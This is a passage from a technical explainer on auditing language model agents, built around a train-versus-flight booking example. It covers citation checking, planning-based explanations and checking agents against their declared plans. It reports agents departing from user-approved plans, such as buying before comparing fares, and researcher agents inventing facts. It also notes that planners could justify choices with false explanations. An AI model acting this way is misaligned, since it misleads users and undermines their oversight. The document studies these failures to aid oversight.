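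In AI-Q, the search traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences and the researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of theirs. This is partly because many of the researchers' mistakes never reached the report. The search also starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the search attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

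About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, where the sentence matched the notes but lacked the right sources. A developer can fix these by restoring the links but has to remove invented facts from the report.

In AI-Q, the passages that searchers copied word for word from single pages were the most reliable text. Only 3.8% of these passages had lost context they needed, while 62.0% of the searchers' own summary sentences had errors. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 tasks, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no clear change in report quality. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information had a similar effect on recall. Each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for some of the gain.

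### How far model judges agree with people

Most of these figures depend on a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. In ALCE, the automatic judge matched human verdicts in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Hirsch and colleagues had both their method and human annotators choose among six labels for 50 sentences, and the two agreed on 76%. The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too, and a third annotator settled their disputes. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but report no agreement rate. Du and colleagues compared their scores for report quality with human ratings, which doesn't test the judge that checked the citations.

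At this error rate, even a judge that is usually right can mislead a reader. Suppose a report has 200 cited claims, 180 supported and 20 unsupported, and the judge classifies 85% of each group correctly. It flags 17 of the unsupported claims but also 27 of the supported ones, so more than half of its warnings are false. It also puts the share of supported claims at 78%, when the true share is 90%.

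A flag from a model judge is therefore a reason to open the passage, and an interface should show the two together. An unflagged claim may still lack support, since the judge in this example misses three of the 20 bad citations. For prices, dates and quotations, a program that searches the saved page for the exact value costs less to run than a model and makes fewer mistakes, although it can't check whether the value refers to the right ticket.

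### What a citation cannot show

A source can support a claim but be wrong. If the railway forgot to update its rules page, claim (b) could have full recall and precision, pass a removal test and still be false. None of the measures in this section accounts for who published a page or when, but an interface can display both next to the passage. This would help a reader notice that the refund terms are three years old or come from a travel forum. A second source adds confidence only if it is independent, and many web pages contain text copied from other pages.

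Citations also don't show whether the agent read anything that contradicts the claim. Suppose it opened two pages with different refund deadlines and cited the one with the later deadline. Recall and precision cover only the cited passages, so the other page wouldn't affect either score. The trace includes both pages, so a program could list every page the agent opened but didn't cite, and a model judge could check each for statements that conflict with the report.

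That check can't find pages the agent never opened. The saved search queries give a reader some idea of how thoroughly it searched. If the agent searched only for "refundable train Vienna Munich", for example, it was unlikely to find passengers' complaints about refused refunds.

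## Explaining a plan by its structure: methods from AI planning

Sources can support the claims in an agent's report, but they don't explain its actions. A user may want to know why the agent read the rail rules before paying, or why it didn't book a flight. Researchers in AI planning derive answers to such questions from a formal description of the task. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, traces many of the methods to work from around 1990. Language model agents usually work without a formal description, so someone has to write one before these methods can help.

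### The travel task as a planning task

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a set of goals. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition, in which a situation is a set of facts true at one moment. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must be true before it) and effects (facts it makes true or false). An action model formally states the preconditions and effects of every action.

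```
action a can run in situation s   if pre(a) ⊆ s
situation after a                 = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)
```

Here pre(a) is the set of preconditions, del(a) is the set of facts the action makes false, and add(a) is the set it makes true. A plan is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and all the goals are true at the end. It is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost.

The travel task might look like this, with ticket prices as the only costs:

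```
START    The user is in Vienna, has no ticket and has spent nothing.

GOALS    The user has a ticket to Munich that arrives by 14:00.
         The ticket is refundable.
         Total spending is at most €220.
         The user has a report that names the cheapest qualifying option.

ACTION                  PRECONDITIONS                 EFFECTS
s1 search trains        none                          train found
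s2 search flights       none                          flights found
s3 read rail rules      train found                   train confirmed refundable
s4 read airline rules   flights found                 airline terms known
s5 buy train ticket     train found,                  user has refundable ticket
                        train confirmed refundable    arriving by 14:00, €118 spent
s6 write report         user has ticket,              report finished
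                        flights found,
                        airline terms known
```

The model also has an action for buying each flight, which the agent can take once it has found the flights and knows the airline terms. Only buying the €260 flight results in a refundable ticket.

This model includes results from the run itself. Before s3 the agent couldn't know that the rail rules would allow a refund, but someone explaining the run afterwards can treat that as given. The precondition "train confirmed refundable" is also the model builder's choice. The railway would sell the ticket to a customer who hadn't read the rules, so the precondition is a rule about careful buying, and a different builder might leave it out.

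### Six questions about a plan

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that people ask about plans. The table's examples come from the travel task, or from variants in which something changes during the run.

| Question | Example | What the answer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Why did you read the rail rules? | Which later action or goal the step serves |
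| Why didn't you do something else? | Why didn't you book a flight? | That the alternative fails or is no better |
| Why is your way cheaper, safer or more efficient? | Why is the train better value than flying? | Both plans, compared on the measure the user cares about |
| Why can't you do that? | Why can't I have a refundable flight for €220? | That no plan meets all the goals |
| Why do you need a new plan now? | Why did you start again when the train sold out? | Which fact the plan relied on has changed |
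| Why don't you need a new plan now? | Why did you carry on when the €260 fare went up? | That the plan doesn't rely on what changed |

People ask for explanations to learn something they don't know, so Fox and colleagues reject answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal". They also point out that "Why did you do that?" is often incomplete. In a short plan, the user can usually see what a step was for and wants to know why the planner didn't choose the action the user had in mind.

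To answer the last two questions, a program can list the facts that the plan's preconditions rely on and watch them for changes. In one of their examples, an underwater robot on an inspection mission discovers at time 215 that it can't travel between two waypoints, a route its plan uses at time 401. Because the connection is on the list, the program can immediately report which fact has changed and which later action will fail. A change to a fact that isn't on the list gives no reason to replan.

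### Why is this step here?

A causal link joins a step that makes a fact true to a later step that needs that fact, provided no step in between makes it false. To explain a step, a program follows its causal links forward until they reach a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey of the field, call this one of the best-known ways to answer the question. For s3, the chain is:

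```
s3 read rail rules
     |  train confirmed refundable
     v
s5 buy train ticket
     |  user has refundable ticket
     v
GOAL: the ticket is refundable
```

A template can turn the chain into a sentence: "Reading the rail rules confirmed that the train was refundable, which the purchase required because you asked for a refundable ticket."

The chain doesn't tell the user much in a plan this short, but it helps more when its two ends are far apart. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, for no obvious reason. The change allowed the network to meet peak demand in the evening, when the load would have been too high to reconfigure it.

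The chain from s4 leads to s6, because the report has to name the cheapest qualifying option, and doesn't pass through the purchase. So the purchase didn't require s4, even though the provenance graph records a link between the two steps. A causal link describes what the plan needed according to the action model, so finding out what influenced the language model still takes a replay.

Steps whose links never reach a goal are worth checking. Chakraborti and colleagues proved in 2017 that every action in an optimal plan must contribute at least one causal link, because removing an action that contributes none would leave a valid plan that costs less. This assumes that every action costs something, which isn't true of the searches in the travel task. An operator could use the same test to find wasted steps in a long run, but the fault may be in the model. If the builder had forgotten to specify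 that the report must name the cheapest option, the links from s2 and s4 would not reach a goal, and two sensible steps would look unnecessary.

### What a validity check proves

A validity check goes through the plan once, from the start. At each action, it confirms that the preconditions are true and then updates the facts. At the end, it confirms that the goals are met. Fox and colleagues do this with a program called VAL, which can also identify the precondition that failed.

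| Change to the plan | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| None | Valid, with €118 spent |
| Swap s1 and s2 | Valid |
| Remove s3 | Fails at s5, because nobody confirmed that the train was refundable |
| Remove s4 | Fails at s6, because the airline terms are unknown |
| Buy the €260 flight at s5 | Every action can run, but spending is €40 over the limit |

A valid result proves that the plan reaches the goals if the model correctly describes the start, the actions and their effects. The proof doesn't depend on where the plan came from, so it works equally well for plans from a planner, a person or a language model. It doesn't show that the plan is a good one. If the user had dropped the condition about refunds, the train would still pass the check, although the €95 flight would be cheaper. Proving that a plan is optimal requires ruling out every cheaper alternative, which usually takes much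 more work.

### Why not the other way?

"Why did you buy the train ticket rather than a refundable flight?" is a contrastive question. Philosophers call the alternative, here the refundable flight, the foil. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) had 15 people look at plans from three scenarios and ask questions about them. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classified 89.9% of all 168 as contrastive questions about a particular decision.

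The largest group, 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used". Another 35 were about why the plan used one action instead of a specific alternative. The statistical test compared only how often people used "why", "how" and "what", so the evidence that the questions were contrastive is the researchers' own classification.

Their method answers a contrastive question by constructing the alternative:

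1. The user asks why the plan is as it is and not some other way.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning task and runs the planner again.
4. It shows the new plan next to the original.

Any plan for the restricted task is also a plan for the original one, so the user is comparing two valid plans. The user can then add another constraint or go back and try a different one. Krarup and colleagues call this a negotiation, and it may end with the user keeping their own plan because they think the planner's model is wrong.

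In the travel task, the constraint is that the user must end up with a refundable flight. The planner finds no plan, because the only such flight costs €260, which is over the spending limit. This answer is correct but not very helpful. If the program lets the planner exceed the limit, the planner finds the flight and the program can explain the choice with figures: a refundable flight would cost €142 more than the train and be €40 over the limit. Relaxing the limit goes beyond the method of Krarup and colleagues, which only adds constraints.

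A planner can satisfy a badly worded constraint in a way the user never intended. Suppose the user requires only that the agent buy the refundable flight at some point, and the spending limit applies to the final balance. The planner could then buy the flight, cancel it for a full refund and buy the train ticket as before. Fox and colleagues describe the general problem, in which the user's action is inserted into a plan and the planner may undo it and return to its original course. They suggest forbidding a return to the earlier situation, but admit that the planner can still rejoin the old plan a few steps later.

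A comparison can also show that the alternative is worse without showing why. Fox and colleagues illustrate this with two rovers that have to collect rock, soil and an image. In the original plan, Rover0 samples the rock, and the mission takes 53 units of time. When they remove that action and plan again, Rover1 does everything, and the mission takes 63. A user might then ask why Rover0 has nothing to do. If the user requires the planner to use Rover0 somewhere, it adds a pointless trip. If the user requires Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without sampling the rock, the planner finds no plan. The reason is in the task description: Rover0 can't reach the soil, and only Rover1 has the right camera for the image.

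The comparison also depends on the measure used. Many planners can only minimise duration, so a plan may be the fastest and still cost more than the user's suggestion. Fox and colleagues propose using VAL to score both plans on whichever measure the user asks about. If the original plan does worse on that measure, a fair answer is that the planner was optimising a different one. The user's suggestion may also look worse than it is because the planner found a poor version of it. Krarup and colleagues note that planners often return a valid plan rather than an optimal one.

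### Why can I not have all of it?

Suppose the user wants to fly, have a refundable ticket and spend at most €220. If the planner reports only "no plan found", the user can't tell which of these wishes to reconsider. It may also be unclear whether no plan exists or the planner just couldn't find one. Sarwar (2025) points out this ambiguity in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a thesis on planning for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change.

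The travel task is small enough to check every option. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that cannot all be met, though they can once any one is dropped. The user's three wishes form one:

| Goal dropped | Plan that meets the other two |
|---|---|
| Flying | Train, refundable, €118 |
| Refundability | Flight, not refundable, €95 |
| €220 limit | Flight, refundable, €260 |

Arriving by 14:00 isn't part of the conflict, so giving up that goal wouldn't help.

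A correction set is a set of goals that the user can drop to make all the remaining ones achievable. It is minimal if dropping only some of them wouldn't be enough. With a single minimal conflict, each goal in it is a correction set by itself. With several conflicts, a correction set must include at least one goal from each. Suppose the user would also like to spend no more than €100. This adds a second minimal conflict, between refundability and the €100 target, because the cheapest refundable option costs €118. There are now three minimal correction sets:

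- refundability, which leaves the €95 flight
- flying and the €100 target, which leaves the train
- both spending limits, which leaves the €260 flight

Dropping refundability resolves both conflicts, but it may not be the best choice because the user may care more about refundability than about everything else on the list.

Eifler and colleagues developed a related method for planning. According to the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, the user asks about yes-or-no properties of plans, and the method answers with other properties that follow from them. In the travel task, a user might ask why they can't have a refundable flight. The answer is that every plan with a refundable flight costs more than €220, which is the same minimal conflict in a different form.

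Other branches of AI also use the idea. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that can't find a suitable route through a telecoms network. The program could explain the failure by listing constraints that can't all be met together and suggesting one to relax, such as the maximum number of hops. For linear constraints, Sarwar uses the equivalent concept, an irreducible infeasible set.

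The survey also covers explanations that propose changing the starting facts instead of the goals. Researchers call such a change an excuse. Here the excuse would be a €40 drop in the refundable flight's fare, to €220, which would let the user have everything. This might be useful to someone who can wait for a sale.

These answers cover only the options in the model. "No refundable flight costs €220 or less" means that s2 didn't find one. If the agent searched only one airline, a better search may remove the conflict, so the explanation should link to the search results.

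### Why does this look wrong to me?

The methods so far assume that the planner's description of the task is correct. But a user may object to a good plan because they have different information. Suppose they believe the €95 flight is refundable. As they see it, the flight meets every condition and costs €23 less than the train, so the agent has made a mistake. Explaining the causal links of the train purchase wouldn't change their mind, since they don't dispute any of them.

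Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an explanation should correct the facts on which the user's picture of the task differs from the planner's. They call this model reconciliation. The program looks for a set of corrections, E, that makes the plan optimal in the user's updated picture:

```
cost of the plan in (user's model + E)  =  lowest cost of any plan in (user's model + E)
```

Before any correction, the left side is €118 and the right side is €95. After the single correction "the €95 fare is not refundable", both sides are €118, and the user can see that the train was the right choice.

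An explanation that satisfies this equation is complete. A minimal complete explanation is the shortest of these. A monotonic explanation stays complete whatever other true corrections the user learns later. For comparison, Chakraborti and colleagues define two simpler kinds of explanation, one that lists every difference between the two models and one that lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan.

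Suppose the user wrongly believes that the €95 flight is refundable, the €260 flight costs €300, and the train costs €130.

| Explanation | Corrections it contains | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Every difference | All three | Yes |
| Differences about actions in the plan | The train's price | No, since the €95 flight still looks better |
| Minimal complete | The €95 flight's refund terms | Yes |
| Minimal monotonic | The €95 flight's refund terms | Yes, and it stays complete |

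The last two differ when one false belief hides the effect of another. Suppose the user wrongly thinks the €95 flight is refundable and lands at 15:00. They agree that the train is the best choice, so the minimal complete explanation is empty. When they later learn that the flight lands before 14:00, the agent's choice looks wrong. A monotonic explanation would have included the refund terms from the start.

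The paper's example is the Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm. The minimal complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too. The monotonic explanation needs two corrections: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it.

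Chakraborti and colleagues tested their search on three standard planning problems, each in several versions, after randomly deleting preconditions and effects to simulate the user's model. In the rover problems, one or two corrections out of ten were enough for a complete explanation. The logistics problems required four or five out of five, so the minimal explanation was little or no shorter than the full list. How much the method shortens the explanation therefore depends on how many of the user's errors affect the plan.

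### A study with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search and rescue mission in a damaged building. A robot inside had an up-to-date map, while its human commander outside had an old one that didn't show which paths rubble had blocked or which new paths had opened.

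In the first part, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve people were told to make clear that the plan was correct and optimal, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Ten others were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal complete explanations. So people can explain plans by marking map changes, but they may not choose the short version unless asked. Many in the first group also added notes in their own words. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

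In the second part, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation or skip the map. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. According to the paper, those who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", though it gives the exact shares only in a chart. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

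These results are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Whenever the robot gave a minimal complete explanation or the full list of differences, the correct answer was that the plan was optimal, so a participant who trusted every explanation without thinking would have scored just as well on those maps. The paper reports accuracy only for people who had asked for an explanation, so it doesn't show how they would have done without one. Every plan was workable and every explanation was true, so the study can't show whether people would notice a bad plan. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but they had never seen it make a mistake.

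The study is also narrower than the theory. The researchers knew exactly what was on each person's map, and the models differed only in what the maps showed. The 27 commanders were aged 19 to 31, and 22 of them were men.

Two other findings are useful to a builder. First, about a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the plan was already the best one on their own map. The theory assumes that a user with the right facts can work out the best plan, but these people evidently couldn't or didn't want to take the risk. Second, some of those who played the robot left out facts that a successful action would make obvious. A commander who has seen the robot go through a corridor doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear. Likewise, a user who reads a trace after the agent has booked a train doesn't need to be told that the train had seats left.

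### Objections and replies

**The system can't read the user's model directly.** Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn it, but assumed for their paper that it was available. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) devote a chapter to obtaining such models, including cases where the system is unsure which one the user has or assumes a typical one. They also stress that the explanation has to use words the user shares with the system. Contrastive planning avoids part of the problem, since the planner doesn't need to know the user's model to test a foil. A question can also be good evidence of what the user believes. Someone who asks "Why not the €95 flight?" probably thinks it meets the conditions, so the program can check that flight against each condition and report the one it fails, without searching through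 possible models.

**The computation grows quickly.** Ten differences between two models give 1,024 combinations of corrections, and checking each one may require solving a planning problem. On one block-stacking problem in the 2017 paper, the search for a minimal complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Searching for minimal conflicts is difficult for the same reason, since 20 goals have more than a million subsets. Chakraborti and colleagues offer a faster approximation that replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks. It usually found explanations of the same length, but in two logistics problems it returned incomplete explanations, with three corrections where the shortest complete explanation had five.

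This objection is less serious for everyday tasks. The travel task has three options, and a program can check every combination of goals almost instantly. Validity checks and causal links also take little computation, even for long plans, because they don't involve searching for alternatives. A builder can provide these for every run and compute the other explanations only when a user asks.

**A "why" question often leaves out the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind.** When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that this was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was why he robbed them at all. "Why did you buy the train ticket?" is ambiguous in the same way. The user may want to know why the agent didn't book a flight, choose a later train, or ask first. The agent can use the travel model to explain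 why it didn't book a flight, but not why it didn't ask first, because the model contains nothing about approval.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people fill in the missing foil. They divided 200 people into four groups, who all read the same 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room that also has air conditioning. One group chose which of three foils someone had in mind when asking why she did it. The other three groups picked, respectively, what could happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, and what could have happened instead. The last group's choices best predicted the foils the first group chose, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what could happen next. People seem to choose the foil by looking back from the outcome and considering what else could have happened.

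Language models were less reliable at this. For each story, Besch and Gerstenberg compared a model's most frequent choice with the most popular human one. Llama-3.1-70B matched it in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the number expected from guessing among three options. Newer models may do better, and the study used a small number of written stories with ready-made answers. Still, the researchers' advice to state the foil explicitly is easy to follow. When a user asks "Why the train?", an interface can offer a few alternatives to click on, including "something else".

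**An explanation is only as accurate as the action model.** If the model wrongly lists the train as refundable, the validity check will pass, the causal links will look sensible and model reconciliation may replace a user's correct belief with the model's error. A related open question in the field, according to Baier and colleagues, is how to account for events that the system's model didn't capture. For example, when the payment tool sent its request twice, the plan was valid in the model but the user paid for two tickets.

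A builder can reduce this risk by having a program check, after each step, whether the model's predicted effects match the results in the log and, for purchases, the seller's own records. Facts in an explanation also need sources, so "The €95 fare is not refundable" should link to the airline rules saved at s4.

The mathematics of model reconciliation does not require corrections to be true. Chakraborti and colleagues only allow corrections that match the planner's model, and they warn that without this rule a planner could give explanations that are false according to its own model. In the travel task, falsely telling the user that the €95 flight had sold out would justify choosing the train just as well as telling them about its refund terms.

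## Explaining the plans of language model agents

The methods from AI planning assume an explicit action model, fixed goals, and a plan that the system follows. A typical language model agent has none of these. Its tools come with instructions for calling them, but no list of what must be true before a call and what changes after it. Its goals come from a request that may be vague ("a cheap trip to Munich") and can shift during the task. It may write a plan, but it chooses each action based on whatever is in its prompt at that moment.

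The table shows how far a builder can still answer the four planning questions when one of these is missing.

| Question | No action model | No fixed goals | The agent didn't follow its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this step here? | No, unless the agent states a purpose | Partly, since steps still support each other but lead to no agreed goal | Yes, using the executed steps as the plan |
| Why not the other way? | Only for options in the trace, such as the €95 flight | Partly, since a program can compare prices and times but not say which plan is better | Yes, using the executed steps |
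| Why can I not have all of it? | Only for options in the trace | No | Yes, because the answer depends on the task, not the plan |
| Why does this look wrong to me? | Partly, since a program can correct a false belief but not prove that the plan is then the best | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, using the executed steps |

The answers in the last column explain what the executed steps achieved, not what the agent intended.

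A builder can fill these gaps by letting a formal planner choose the actions, by comparing the agent's run with a plan the agent wrote beforehand, or by reconstructing an action model from old traces.

### Letting a formal planner choose

Here a person writes the action model, a planner finds the plan, and a language model only translates between the user and the planner. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, describe a system of this kind. It uses a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, in four roles:

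- **Question suggester:** offers one to three questions that fit the current plan.
- **Question translator:** decides which of six types a question belongs to and which goals it concerns.
- **Goal translator:** turns a new wish into a formula, so that "never bring kids shopping" becomes "at no time at(kid, store)".
- **Explanation translator:** puts the computed answer into ordinary language.

Suppose the current plan is to take the train and the user asks, "How could I fly instead?" The question translator classifies this as a "how" question about flying. A separate program uses the minimal conflicts to find that the user can fly only by giving up the refund or the €220 limit. The explanation translator then writes this as a sentence. The language model could still word the answer badly, but it doesn't determine whether a suitable flight exists.

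The six question types came from interviews with future users at a manufacturing company. Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to form questions. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended and asked a narrow range of questions, so the researchers added the suggester. In the main study, 61.7% of participants' questions came from its suggestions.

That study gave 131 people, recruited online, 15 minutes to plan a family's day. They chose from 19 activities, each worth some points. The activities couldn't all fit into the day and had 224 minimal conflicts. One group used the language model interface. The other chose from a fixed list of the same question types and got answers from templates.

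| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, and individual scores varied so much that a true difference of a point in either direction would fit the data. But participants found the language model interface significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. They also needed fewer questions with it, partly because one question, such as whether any other activity would fit, could trigger many queries to the explanation program.

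In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations help people who use them most, but more motivated participants may have both asked more and tried harder. The study left out anyone who never used the explanations. Participants saw which activities conflicted but not the plans themselves, so the study tested whether explanations help people choose goals, not whether they help people understand a plan.

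### Translation errors and costs

This approach typically fails by correctly answering the wrong question. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most of the errors were needless requests for clarification or questions that went straight to the explanation translator without any calculation. Skipping the calculation is the more serious error, because the user may get a fluent answer that the planner never checked. The interface reduces the risk of misunderstandings by first showing the user its interpretation of the question.

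The researchers switched off the goal translator during the study so that everyone had the same task. They also didn't measure whether the explanation translator summarised conflicts correctly, which matters when there are 224 of them.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested goal translation separately. PDDL is the standard formal language for planning tasks. Six models translated goals that video game testers had written informally. Each model was correct more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. But a task often has several goals. If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would translate all four goals of the travel task correctly only about 85% of the time.

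The main drawback is that someone has to write an action model for each kind of task. Fouilhé and colleagues also wrote 5 to 12 examples for each language model role. Computing the conflicts took so long that they did it before the study, which was possible only because the goals were fixed. This approach suits a company that plans similar deliveries every day but is hard to justify for an agent that books a train in the morning and edits a spreadsheet in the afternoon.

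### Can language models plan after all?

Fouilhé and colleagues leave the planning to a formal planner because they consider language models unreliable at complex planning. They support this partly by citing *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) conclude nearly the opposite in that paper.

The current version of that paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, some with solutions of more than 1,000 steps, and checked every proposed plan with the validity checker VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best of three formal planners solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, so that the models couldn't rely on the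 meaning of words, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan. They are weaker evidence of reliability, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks and its lead over the best planner was small. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in the rover domain, where the planners solved 28 to 34. Familiarity may have helped it, because its reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains even under random names. It also needed far more computing power than the planners, which often finish within seconds on a single processor core.

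If a language model can plan this well, a builder can have it propose both the plan and the alternative for a contrastive question, and use VAL to check them. A formal planner is still useful for questions about what is impossible. A model's failure to find a refundable flight under €220 doesn't prove that none exists, so it can't establish a minimal conflict. A formal planner can prove this if it searches every possibility before running out of time. Model reconciliation needs the same kind of proof, because it has to show that no better plan exists. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that formal planners are still far better at finding the shortest one.

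Better planning by language models doesn't remove the need for an action model either. Corrêa and colleagues gave every model a complete formal description of each task, and VAL needs one too.

A language model can also write a planning program instead of planning each task itself. *GenePlan* (2026) uses models from the GPT-4o family to improve such programs over many rounds. The programs scored 0.91 on average, where 1 means matching the best known plan for every task. Fast Downward, the formal planner on which Fouilhé and colleagues built their system, scored 0.93. A developer can read and test such a program before using it, unlike a plan that a model generates during the run.

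### Comparing the run with a written plan

Most agents will continue to choose their own actions. A builder can still have the agent commit to a plan and then check whether it followed it:

1. The agent writes a plan before acting, with the conditions for each step.
2. The user edits or accepts the plan.
3. A program matches each executed step to a step in the plan and checks its conditions.
4. The program records any departure, such as a step that is missing, extra, out of order or too early.
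5. If the agent revises the plan, the harness saves the new version and the time, so that a reader can tell a revision from a departure.

*Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes the web agent from the pizza example, covers the beginning of this procedure. The user sees the plan in an editor and can change it before the agent acts. The interface then shows progress by counting completed steps, but a count alone can't show whether the agent did them in the right order.

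Agents often depart from the plans they declare. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary agent loop, which didn't enforce the plans. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent did every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between. Agents kept their plans in 22% to 45% of runs on three sets of tasks, according to the abstract, but the detailed results go as low as 12%. Agents kept longer plans less often. In simulated household tasks, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

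These figures are uncertain because it is often unclear whether an agent has done a step. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each of them was about the same (0.31 and 0.34). *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) sorted the actions of coding agents into four phases (finding the faulty code, reproducing the bug, fixing it and testing the fix), and two people and a program agreed almost perfectly (0.99). Labelling single actions is easier than judging whole runs, but the contrast suggests that plans should use a fixed vocabulary. For example, "Call the fare rules tool for the airline" is easier to match to a trace than "check the terms".

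A builder can also make the harness carry out the plan step by step, so that the agent can't change the order. When Oota and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4, its success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 56%. Their abstract reports a much larger gain, to 92%, but that version tried several plans and chose the best result, so the gain partly reflects the extra attempts. A fixed plan can't adapt to changes, such as a train selling out.

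An agent can depart from its plan without making a mistake. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents had different plans or none. The standard four-phase plan helped overall, and repeating it every five steps helped further. But some agents got stuck because they followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug and wrote a faulty test. Without a plan, they skipped that phase and fixed the bug. Agents could also do worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan, so a user who deletes a step in an editor may make the agent perform worse.

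### A purchase before the comparison

In the travel task, suppose the agent's plan is to search for trains and flights, read both sets of fare rules, buy a ticket and write the report. The trace shows a different order:

```
PLAN    s1  s2  s3  s4  s5  s6
TRACE   s1  s2  s3  s5  s4  s6
```

The agent bought the train ticket before it read the airline's rules, although the plan the user had accepted committed it to reading the rules first. A validity check against the action model would still pass, because the purchase required only that the agent had found the train and confirmed that the ticket was refundable.

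Liu and colleagues score compliance with three measures, which give the following results here:

```
planned steps that appear in the run              6 of 6
planned steps in the right relative order         5 of 6
planned kinds of step, out of all kinds that
appear in the plan or the run                     6 of 6

score = (6/6 × 5/6 × 6/6)^(1/3) = 0.94
```

Swapping the two searches would also give 0.94, although that change is harmless. A score is useful for comparing thousands of runs, but a user needs to know which condition the agent broke and whether it mattered:

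```
The agent bought the ticket earlier than planned.

Plan       Read both sets of fare rules, then buy.
Run        Bought the train ticket for €118 (s5) before reading
           the airline's rules (s4).
Effect     None on the choice. The €95 flight is not refundable,
           so the train was the only option that qualified.
Options    Keep the ticket, or return it by the day before departure.
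```

The "Effect" line should come from comparing the rules saved at s4 with the user's conditions, not from the agent's own account. If those rules had shown that the €95 flight was refundable, the user would have paid €23 too much, and that should come first in the notice. The notice gives no reason for the deviation because the trace doesn't contain one, and asking the model would only produce another statement to check.

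The departure from the plan would also make the statement "The agent compared all three options and chose the train" false, because the agent hadn't seen the airline's refund terms when it paid. Claim (c), that the train was the cheapest option that met the conditions, is still supported, because the agent read those terms before writing the report.

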